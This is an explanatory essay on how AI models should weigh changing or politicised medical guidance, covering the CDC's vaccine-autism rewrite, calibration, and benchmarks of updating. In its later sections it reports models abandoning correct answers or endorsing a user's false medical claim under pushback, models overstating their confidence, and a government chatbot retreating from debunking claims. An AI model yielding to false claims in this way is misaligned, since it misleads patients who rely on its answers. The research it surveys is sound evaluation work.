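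Observational studies misled doctors about hormone therapy because the women who took it were healthier to begin with. A similar bias could hide a substantial harm from MMR only if vaccinated children started with a much lower risk of autism, by about enough to cancel the harm, in several countries with different health systems. A bias that large is hard to believe, though a small one is plausible because parents who already have an autistic child may avoid the vaccine.

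The reviews the agency quotes all date from 2021 or earlier, and the main finding of the Danish aluminium study goes against the new wording. The agency could still reply that it was correcting an old exaggeration, which doesn't require new evidence. Whether that reply is fair depends on what it means to rule something out.

### What a study can rule out

No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has a margin of error. Larger studies shrink that margin but never eliminate it.

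Voices for Vaccines' *Correcting this week's misinformation* (2025), a fact-check by an advocacy group, cites a 2019 Danish study by Hviid, Hansen and colleagues. They followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism, and compared those who had the MMR vaccine with those who didn't. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 15% fewer diagnoses among vaccinated children to 2% more. Because about 1 in 100 of the children had a diagnosis, a 2% increase would mean roughly two extra cases for every 10,000 children vaccinated.

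Suppose that a study of the same design had found no difference at all, with a hazard ratio of exactly 1. The table shows the largest increase that would still lie within its confidence interval. To halve the margin of error, researchers need about four times as many children:

| Children in the study | Largest increase still within the interval |
|---|---|
| 657,461 | About 10% |
| 2.6 million | About 5% |
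| 10.5 million | About 2% |

(The real study excluded increases above 2% because its estimate happened to fall below 1.)

The CDC's statement is true if "not ruled out" means that some tiny effect remains possible, but it would be equally true of everyday things such as bread. When doctors say that something doesn't cause a disease, they normally mean that good studies have looked for an effect and excluded any large enough to matter. The agency has adopted a stricter standard for one sentence about vaccines, and a reader who doesn't notice will take "not ruled out" as a hint that there is a real effect.

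The interval accounts for chance but not for confounding, and it describes an average. If the vaccine caused autism in one child in 100,000, the Danish study would have contained about six extra cases among more than 6,500, too few to detect. The researchers also looked separately at children with an autistic brother or sister, who might be more vulnerable, and found no consistent increase there either.

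A well-calibrated model would be very confident that MMR doesn't raise the risk of autism by any amount that should affect a parent's decision. There is less direct evidence on each of the other infant vaccines, but still no good reason to suspect them. This position is slightly more cautious than the CDC's 2024 wording, and a model can say so without accepting the 2025 wording.

### Does the rewrite itself count as evidence?

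A model should usually give some weight to an announcement from a public health agency, because the agency's experts may have seen data or noticed a problem that others missed. Fiona Havers, a former CDC official, told Good Morning America that several experts used to review changes to the agency's communications. If they had reviewed and approved this change, that would have been a reason to look at the studies again.

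But Kennedy held his view before he took charge, and Houry says the agency's scientists weren't involved. The rewrite was therefore about as likely whether or not vaccines cause autism, so by Bayes' rule it should leave the odds that they do almost unchanged.

This is a problem for search systems because two remedies for outdated advice would backfire. Ranking newer documents higher would put the rewritten page above the older reviews it quotes, and marking replaced guidance as expired would discard the 2024 version. Both remedies rely on organisations changing their advice because they have learned something. Many search systems also divide pages into short passages, so one search could return the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" and another the paragraph below it, which contradicts it.

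### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Those models were presumably trained on a good deal of vaccine research, but under the stated policy the chatbot should base its answers only on official sources.

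Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked the government's AI chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the day after the chatbot launched, Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Anyone who scores such a test has to choose whether to mark answers against the CDC's current page or against the studies. If a chatbot answered that nobody has ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, it would be correct by the CDC's page but misleading by the studies.

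The policy doesn't determine which answer to give, either. The 2021 review came from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which is part of Kennedy's department. The reviews that found strong evidence on MMR are therefore as official as the page that discounts them, and a chatbot limited to government documents still has to choose which ones to rely on.

On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". A chatbot that follows the policy can't give a second opinion on official advice, because that advice is its only source.

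The answers of the US government's new chatbot depend on the people who run it, so results from testing it one day may not hold the next. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The chatbot then stopped answering some political questions, though it continued to contradict some of his other claims.

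General chatbots have a wider choice of sources. CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study that BMJ Open published in 2026. Researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five subjects, and about half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, but epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the researchers still rated 22% of the 50 vaccine answers as problematic.

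These figures are a poor guide to the present problem. The researchers asked their questions in February 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since. The questions also came nine months before the rewrite, when a chatbot that copied the CDC would have given the same answer about autism as one that followed the studies.

### Official sources that disagree

The day after the rewrite, Illinois health director Sameer Vohra publicly rejected it. In *Director Vohra responds to website's unfounded claims on vaccines and autism* (2025), the Illinois Department of Public Health accuses the CDC of adding "false linkages between vaccines and autism" to its site. A parent in Chicago therefore has conflicting official answers from the state and federal governments.

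Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are creating their own. The American Medical Association's patient website, *Did you ask your doctor*, links to the association's own recommendations on vaccines for the respiratory virus season. KRDO, an American broadcaster, lists the American Academy of Pediatrics and several autism organisations as alternatives to the CDC. It also quotes the autism researcher Alycia Halladay, who says that Britain, Canada, Mexico and countries in Europe still hold that vaccines do not cause autism.

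Official American sources no longer agree, so a model cannot copy a single official position. Most experts who study vaccines or autism still seem to think what they thought in 2024. A model can usually treat guidelines and expert opinion as one consensus, but on this question it has to distinguish between them.

It would be an overreaction to stop using the CDC as a source altogether. One scientist told The Transmitter, a news site about autism and brain research, that most of the agency's other information on autism was accurate and helpful, but Houry says she wouldn't trust its information on autism. A model doesn't need to settle that disagreement if it checks important claims one at a time.

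### How to check a change

A model that finds a change in official guidance could go through four steps:

1. Find out what evidence the change cites, how old it is and what its main results were. If none of it is new, ask whether the old wording claimed too much.
2. Compare the new position with those of bodies that don't answer to the same government, preferably in several countries, and give more weight to those that reviewed the studies themselves.
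3. State the official position accurately and give its date, even if the evidence points the other way.
4. Say whether the evidence has changed, and adjust confidence only if it has.

The first step needs some care, because officials sometimes have to act before a study is published. In April 1989 the FDA warned doctors about encainide and flecainide more than three months before the journal article appeared. A model that insisted on a published paper would have ignored the warning. But the FDA could cite a trial in which patients had died, while in November 2025 the CDC cited a government assessment of the causes of autism that had no results yet. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, found that by August 2026 Kennedy's research had still produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism.

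In September 2026, the news digest *Media Monitor* mentioned a 2025 World Health Organization review that also found that vaccines don't cause autism. Many medical societies rely on the same 40 or so studies, so counting the organisations that agree would exaggerate the support.

The third step matters because people ask different questions. A student who asks for the CDC's position should get the new wording, with its date. A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism should hear first that large studies have found no link, and then that the CDC has described the matter as unsettled since November 2025 without citing a new study that establishes a link. If the model left out the CDC's position, the parent might find it later and wonder what else the model had withheld.

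If the evidence has not changed, a vague answer that "experts disagree" about childhood vaccines would be inaccurate, and could lead a parent to put off a vaccine that protects the child. In July 2026, *Senator backs Trump CDC pick Schwartz, boosting path to confirmation* (Aboulenein, 2026) described the worst return of measles to the United States in three decades and attributed it to falling childhood vaccination.

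A model that follows these steps can still change its answer. If the government's assessment produced a large, careful study that found more autism among vaccinated children, and other researchers could check the data, the model should become less confident in the old answer. Unlike the CDC's rewrite, the change to the hormone therapy label came with a new analysis of trial results by age, which a model could have weighed.

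### When critics would welcome the change

The same steps should apply when guidance changes in the other direction. In July 2026, Cassidy was deciding whether to support Erica Schwartz, Trump's choice to lead the CDC. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency had altered its page on vaccines and autism, though the page still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based.

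By early September, the agency had removed the footnote about the agreement with Cassidy's committee. It wrote instead that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism and that it would update the page as reliable evidence appeared. Critics of the rewrite might prefer the new footnote, because the old one implied that only a political bargain had kept the heading in place. But the agency cited no new study and left the text below the heading unchanged. A model should describe the new footnote accurately and be no more confident than before that vaccines are safe.

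The case would be harder if a future health secretary restored the 2024 wording, because a model that had disagreed with the CDC might seem to have been proved right. But if a politician ordered the change, it would provide as little evidence about autism as the rewrite did. If the agency's scientists had reviewed the studies again and published their reasons, their judgement would deserve some weight, whichever conclusion they reached.

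## How should a model express doubt about contested guidance?

A model should say how much doubt there is and why, and it should express none when the evidence is strong. A reader told only that "guidance on this is evolving" can't tell whether the studies are weak, the experts disagree or the model is out of date. The model also has to detect when its answer may be wrong, and so far models tend to sound too confident on hard questions.

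### Three kinds of doubt

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three forms of uncertainty in health care: imprecise estimates, conflict between experts and a lack of information. For a patient, there is little difference between an imprecise estimate and a lack of information, since both mean that the evidence is weak. A language model's answers are also uncertain because guidance may have changed since the model's training text ended.

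| Source of doubt | Example | What a model could say | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Compression stockings after a stroke, in 2008 | "Nobody has properly tested this in people like you." | Weigh the side effects and cost, since more searching won't settle it |
| Expert disagreement | Whether early hormone therapy protects the heart | "Specialists disagree, mostly about how far to trust observational studies." | Ask a doctor which view they take, and why |
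| Out-of-date model | A guideline revised after the training text ended | "My information may be a year old, and this guideline changes often." | Look up the current version |

Confusing a model's outdated knowledge with a lack of evidence can do harm. If the model is merely out of date, telling a patient that the evidence is uncertain is a false claim about medicine, and the patient may give up on a question that a current guideline answers. If nobody has run a trial, a patient who is advised to look up the latest guidance may find a firmly worded guideline and take it for proof.

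All three can apply at once, as they do for the man with the beta-blocker. Telling him only that the evidence is mixed would leave out the most useful point, that the new results concern hearts like his.

A model with a search tool can often find out whether its information is out of date. It should do so before it answers and give the date of what it found.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model many questions, have it give the probability that each answer is right, and compare those probabilities with the share of answers that are right. Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 medical questions right. Model A gives a probability of 95% every time, and Model B gives 80% every time. Model C gives 90% for 80 of its answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% for the other 20, of which 8 are right.

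The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of right answers. The Brier score also reflects the errors on individual answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model B's score is (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) ÷ 100 = 0.16.

| Model | Average confidence | Right answers | Calibration gap | Brier score |
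|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | +15 points | 0.18 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.12 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. A reader with time to check 20 of its answers would have to pick them at random and would find about 4 of the 20 mistakes. The same reader would find 12 mistakes by checking the 20 answers that Model C was least sure of.

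A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer has the same fault. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is right. At most, a newcomer may learn from it that chatbots make mistakes.

More detailed warnings may not help people decide when to use a chatbot either. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the standard line "AI can make mistakes" or a set of cards describing specific risks, with examples. Everyone then read the same five health conversations. On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, but people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot hardly differed, at 3.97 and 3.85. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show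 the effect of the standard line by itself.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Models are somewhat too confident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which the average does not show. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they stated a 34% chance, but the true chance was about 10%. One likely explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

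Models do worse on recent reversals than on old ones, so they are probably most overconfident about recent ones, although Michael and colleagues didn't test medical guidance.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and they answered 54.2% of the questions correctly. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% but answered only 52.8% correctly.

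In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was among the newest, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

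A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right compared with Gemini's 82.7%. The volunteer must therefore have been better at recognising which answers might be wrong. This was one person answering puzzles, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors would compare.

Very small models are much worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when just asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities that the models assigned to possible words as they wrote separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentages did. These models therefore contain some information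 about their reliability that doesn't reach the user.

### How often do models guess?

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in six fields, including health and law. Its "hallucination rate" measures guessing by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

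The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

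A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on this test. The published scores make it possible to work out, for three of the others, roughly how many of 100 questions each would get right and wrong:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
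|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

When Argon commits to an answer, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus, but Opus answers 17 more questions correctly. Many people would accept the extra mistakes on a trivia question. Someone asking about the dose of a heart drug probably shouldn't, because when Argon doesn't commit to an answer, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

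Developers can quickly change how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

### What readers make of doubt

Even a well-calibrated model has to put its doubt into words, and people differ considerably in what they take a word like "likely" to mean. GRADE deals with this by giving each level of certainty a fixed wording, which *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out:

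| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The drug may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The effects of the drug are very uncertain |

Cochrane's scheme, which *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces, also covers the size of the effect. For example, a drug "probably" reduces strokes "slightly", or a treatment results in "little to no difference". This wording distinguishes uncertainty about whether a treatment works from evidence that it has little or no effect, which vague hedges fail to do. In 2008 it was uncertain whether stockings prevented clots after a stroke. After the 2009 trial, a model could have said that thigh-length stockings make little or no difference.

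A patient who has never heard of GRADE won't know that "may" stands for low certainty. A model could use the standard word and add the reason in plain language, for example "it may help, but the only trials were small".

Expressing doubt as a numeric range seems to reduce trust less than a vague caveat does. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed 1,122 people a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

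A second experiment varied the size of the stated uncertainty. Doubling the range, or changing "somewhat" to "a lot", made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers without context apparently notice the presence of a caveat more than its size. A model that attaches a caveat to a well-established fact may therefore lower trust in it nearly as much as if the fact were in real doubt.

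Other results are more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists, and another in which words like "may" and "possibly" had no effect on credibility.

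It matters more whether people rely on a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty, one saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw shading on each uncertain word.

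None of this made people more accurate: every group got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model slightly more often (73% of the time) than people who saw no uncertainty information (67%). Scores for each step made people less likely to open the links that came with an answer (32% compared with 56%), perhaps because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. The uncertainty scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and models of this kind are often confident even when wrong, so better scores might have helped more.

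Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more than "There is an uncertainty, but..." did. The first phrase makes clear that the doubt is about this answer, while the second leaves unclear what is uncertain.

### Does admitting doubt early protect trust?

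When advice changes, people who heard it stated with certainty may feel misled. Batteux and colleagues tested this in November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and the other half read that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Everyone then learned that better research put the figure nearer 40%.

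Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the single figure. The differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Admitting doubt reduced the loss even though the range had also been too high, with 40% falling below it.

However, the confident announcement also promised that the vaccine would significantly reduce infections and allow restrictions to end, so the broken promises may have mattered as much as the missing range. People may also judge a chatbot differently from an official. Still, the result suggests that a model loses no trust at first by giving a range and a reason for it, and may keep more trust if the advice is later overturned.

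### Three answers about hormone therapy

A 52-year-old woman asks whether hormone therapy is safe for hot flashes. An overconfident model might write, "Yes, it's safe. The FDA has removed the old warnings, and starting at your age will protect your heart." But most of the warnings only moved from the boxed section of the label to another section, the heart benefit is unproven, and the answer doesn't mention that some women shouldn't take hormones at all.

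An evasive model might tell a woman who asks about hormone therapy: "Hormone therapy has both benefits and risks, and experts have different views. Every woman is different, so please consult a healthcare professional." Nothing in this is false, but she could have read the same about almost any drug.

A calibrated answer might run as follows:

| The answer, sentence by sentence | What the sentence does |
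|---|---|
| "For most healthy women of 52, hormone therapy is a reasonable choice if hot flashes are bothering you." | Answers the question and says whom the answer covers |
| "It works well against them." | States a well-supported fact without a hedge |
| "In the main trial of estrogen plus a progestin, about 8 more women in every 10,000 got breast cancer each year, and about 8 more had a blood clot in the lungs." | Gives the size of the main risks |
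| "Those women were 63 on average and all took the same kind of pill, so your own risk may be different." | Explains why the evidence is weaker for her |
| "Specialists disagree about whether starting at your age protects the heart, so I wouldn't take it for that reason." | Reports a disagreement and what to do about it |
| "Have you ever had breast cancer or a blood clot, or had your uterus removed?" | Asks for facts that would change the answer |
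| "American labels changed in 2026 and I haven't checked for anything newer, so ask your doctor or pharmacist about the current advice." | Admits that the model may be out of date and says where to check |

The answer contains all three kinds of doubt, each next to the claim it affects. If the model had searched, it could have replaced the last sentence with the date of the label it found.

### The same question at 68

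If the woman is 68, the recommendation itself has to change. The answer might begin, "At 68, I'd be cautious about starting hormone therapy. I'd ask your doctor first about hormone-free treatments for hot flashes."

The trial figures now need a weaker caveat, because the trials enrolled many women of about her age. The model should add the dementia findings, which would have been a poor reason to worry a woman of 52, and say that the effect on the heart is unclear for women who start in their sixties. It can drop the remark about protecting the heart, since she is well past menopause.

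The model also needs to ask whether she is thinking of starting hormones or has taken them since she was 52. The trials tested the effects of starting hormones, so they are weaker evidence about whether a long-term user should stop.

### When a hedge would mislead

Suppose another man who had a heart attack has an ejection fraction of 30%. He has read that beta-blockers don't work and asks whether he can stop taking his. A cautious-sounding model might reply that recent research has raised questions about these drugs and that recommendations vary. That is true of beta-blockers after heart attacks in general, but it could lead him to stop a drug that may be keeping him alive.

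A better answer would be: "Keep taking it. Beta-blockers save lives in people whose hearts pump as weakly as yours. The new trials that found no benefit were in people whose hearts pump normally." The model has no reason to add that the science is evolving. If the drug makes him feel unwell, the model can suggest asking his doctor about the dose.

Unnecessary doubt is a calibration error, just as unwarranted confidence is. If a model uses "may" for claims that turn out to be right 99% of the time, its users can no longer tell those claims from uncertain ones.

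### Don't patients need a recommendation?

A model can be unsure of a fact and still give firm advice, so a careful account of the evidence need not leave patients to work out what to do alone. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* describes GRADE's ratings of the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation as separate processes.

Advice can be firm even when the facts are uncertain. Nobody can be sure whether the beta-blocker still helps the man in the opening example, but a model can tell him plainly not to stop it before he sees his doctor. The evidence that hormones relieve hot flashes is strong, but advice to the woman of 52 should still leave room for her own judgement, because the choice depends on how badly she sleeps and how she feels about a small added risk of cancer.

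The vaccine experiment suggests that people can take in advice and doubt about it at the same time. The announcement that gave a range also called the vaccine "the best available option", and its readers were initially just as willing to be vaccinated as readers of the confident version. In an earlier study that Batteux and colleagues cite, officials said they were "not sure exactly how effective it will be", and both trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell. A model should probably give its advice first and then say how sure it is of the facts behind it.

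## How can one test whether a model updates appropriately?

One test is to ask a model how confident it is in a claim, show it evidence of known strength, and check whether its confidence changes by about the right amount. The test should check both whether the model keeps a belief that good evidence has refuted and whether it drops a sound belief because of weak evidence or an insistent user. It needs to cover both errors because a model that always gives way avoids the first, and a model that never changes its mind avoids the second. The largest medical tests so far mostly measure whether a model follows the newest guideline, which isn't quite the same as weighing evidence well.

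### Giving way and correcting mistakes

When a user asks "Are you sure?", the question contains no evidence, so a right answer should survive it. A model might still use the chance to look again and find a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both outcomes. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a scripted user then doubted each answer without giving a reason. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions:

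| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Most studies of this behaviour count only the right answers that a model abandons. Qwen3-4B did worse by that count when it could reason, even though its final answers were right more often.

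Lee gives a formula for how a challenge changes a model's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first, *k* the share of those right answers it abandons when challenged, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. The challenge raises accuracy as long as *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), which is 76% here. It is more likely to hurt a model that is nearly always right, because that model has few wrong answers to correct.

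Making a model less likely to change its answers can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar trade-off in leading models. They suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 in a test that measured only deference to users, but it also rejected most suggestions from trustworthy sources. Telling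 models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical experiment on pushback, with 1.2 million trials of five open models. Models endorsed a user's false medical claim 2.5% of the time when it came in the opening question. When the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly, models gave up the correct answer for it 7.0% of the time. In these later challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson.

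Citing several invented studies in the opening question raised the rate of giving in from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the studies were cited after the model had answered, they lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%, perhaps because models then spent more of their written reasoning examining them. For challenges made after the answer, rates also differed widely between models, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek R1. But every challenge in this experiment was false, so a model that rejected every challenge would have got a perfect score.

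### Does the model take up a new guideline?

Zeng and colleagues looked for the opposite error, failing to adopt a real change. Their test, ChronoEvo (October 2026), contains 1,709 revisions from 275 guideline series. GPT-5 extracted the changes by comparing successive versions of each guideline and then, in a separate step, checked them against both versions.

ChronoEvo has three conditions, which differ in what the model can see:

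| Condition | Old recommendation | Passages from the new guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Prior only | Yes | No |
| Closed book | No | No |

The results below all come from the full-evidence condition, where a wrong answer means that the model failed to use the evidence it was given. In the closed-book condition, a wrong answer may only mean that the model never learned the new guideline.

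GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it reflected the change at all (recognition), whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation). Six of the 14 models scored as follows:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
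| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

All 14 models recognised more changes than they fully incorporated, by 20 to 37 percentage points. Larger models in the same family usually did better overall, but the gap between recognising and incorporating changes stayed about the same. Extra medical training didn't remove it either.

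The breakdown by type of revision is for Qwen3-4B. When a new guideline removed a recommendation, the model fully incorporated the change 72.0% of the time. When a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, the model detected the change 94.5% of the time but fully incorporated only 41.1% of the changes. It kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers about changes in a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% of answers about new recommendations. Missing changes in strength or certainty is a problem because committees often express new doubt about a treatment by weakening the recommendation for it.

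An incomplete answer can still be clinically correct. Two surgeons assessed 300 answers, a sample that deliberately over-represented certain types of revision. They judged that 92% of the answers recognised the change, 79% were clinically correct and 52% were complete. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong. The surgeons were slightly stricter than GPT-5, which had rated 57% of the same answers as complete.

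Zeng and colleagues also tried telling Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old advice. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the updated evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be due to chance. The main problem was therefore probably that the model tended to leave out details, such as which patients the new advice covers, rather than that it relied too much on the old advice.

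### Made-up outdated advice

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested for both errors with a benchmark called DriftMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from current guidelines, mainly on HIV and diabetes, and wrote a conflicting version of each to stand in for outdated advice. Some versions changed an age limit or a diagnostic threshold, and others named a different treatment. A language model then worked both versions into 4,290 patient scenarios, most of which also contained a possible distraction, such as a patient who had diagnosed himself.

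A good model would endorse the current advice and reject the invented advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of the current advice but rejected only 28% of the invented advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% and rejected 40%. Its average of the two rates, 65%, was the highest of the seven models, while a model that endorsed everything would have scored 50%. A test that asked only about current advice would have missed how often both models failed to reject invented advice.

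The models also contradicted themselves. Even the most consistent, Ministral-8B, endorsed both versions in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one.

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. They let models retrieve the current recommendations, and they trained three small models to prefer the current version to the invented one. The table shows how often two of these models endorsed both versions of a pair:

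| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Retrieval and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 70% | 26% |

Retrieval alone made these two models more contradictory, although it helped most of the others. The combination worked best, but the researchers had trained the models until they memorised the 195 pairs used in the test. The improvement therefore shows that a model can apply memorised advice to a new patient, but not that it would handle the next revision.

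The researchers made up the old advice, so a model that endorsed it may have been agreeing with a plausible statement rather than remembering outdated advice. ChronoEvo is more realistic in this respect, because committees once recommended what it treats as outdated.

### What agreement with the newest guideline leaves out

ChronoEvo and DriftMedQA treat the current guideline as the right answer, so they reward a model for following the current consensus. MedChangeQA and TempoMed-Bench treat the newest review or guideline as correct. Such a test in 2008 would have penalized a model for doubting the use of compression stockings after a stroke. A new version a year later might have marked the same doubt as correct, but it would have given the model no credit for having been right earlier.

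The tests also assume that guidance changes because the evidence has changed, which wasn't the case when the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. They can still show whether a chatbot gives up-to-date advice, but to test whether it weighs evidence well, researchers need an answer key that doesn't depend on what a committee currently recommends.

### Does confidence move by the right amount?

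One can test a model's updates against its own probabilities. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model how likely a claim is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. From these answers, they use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence, and compare this with what it says.

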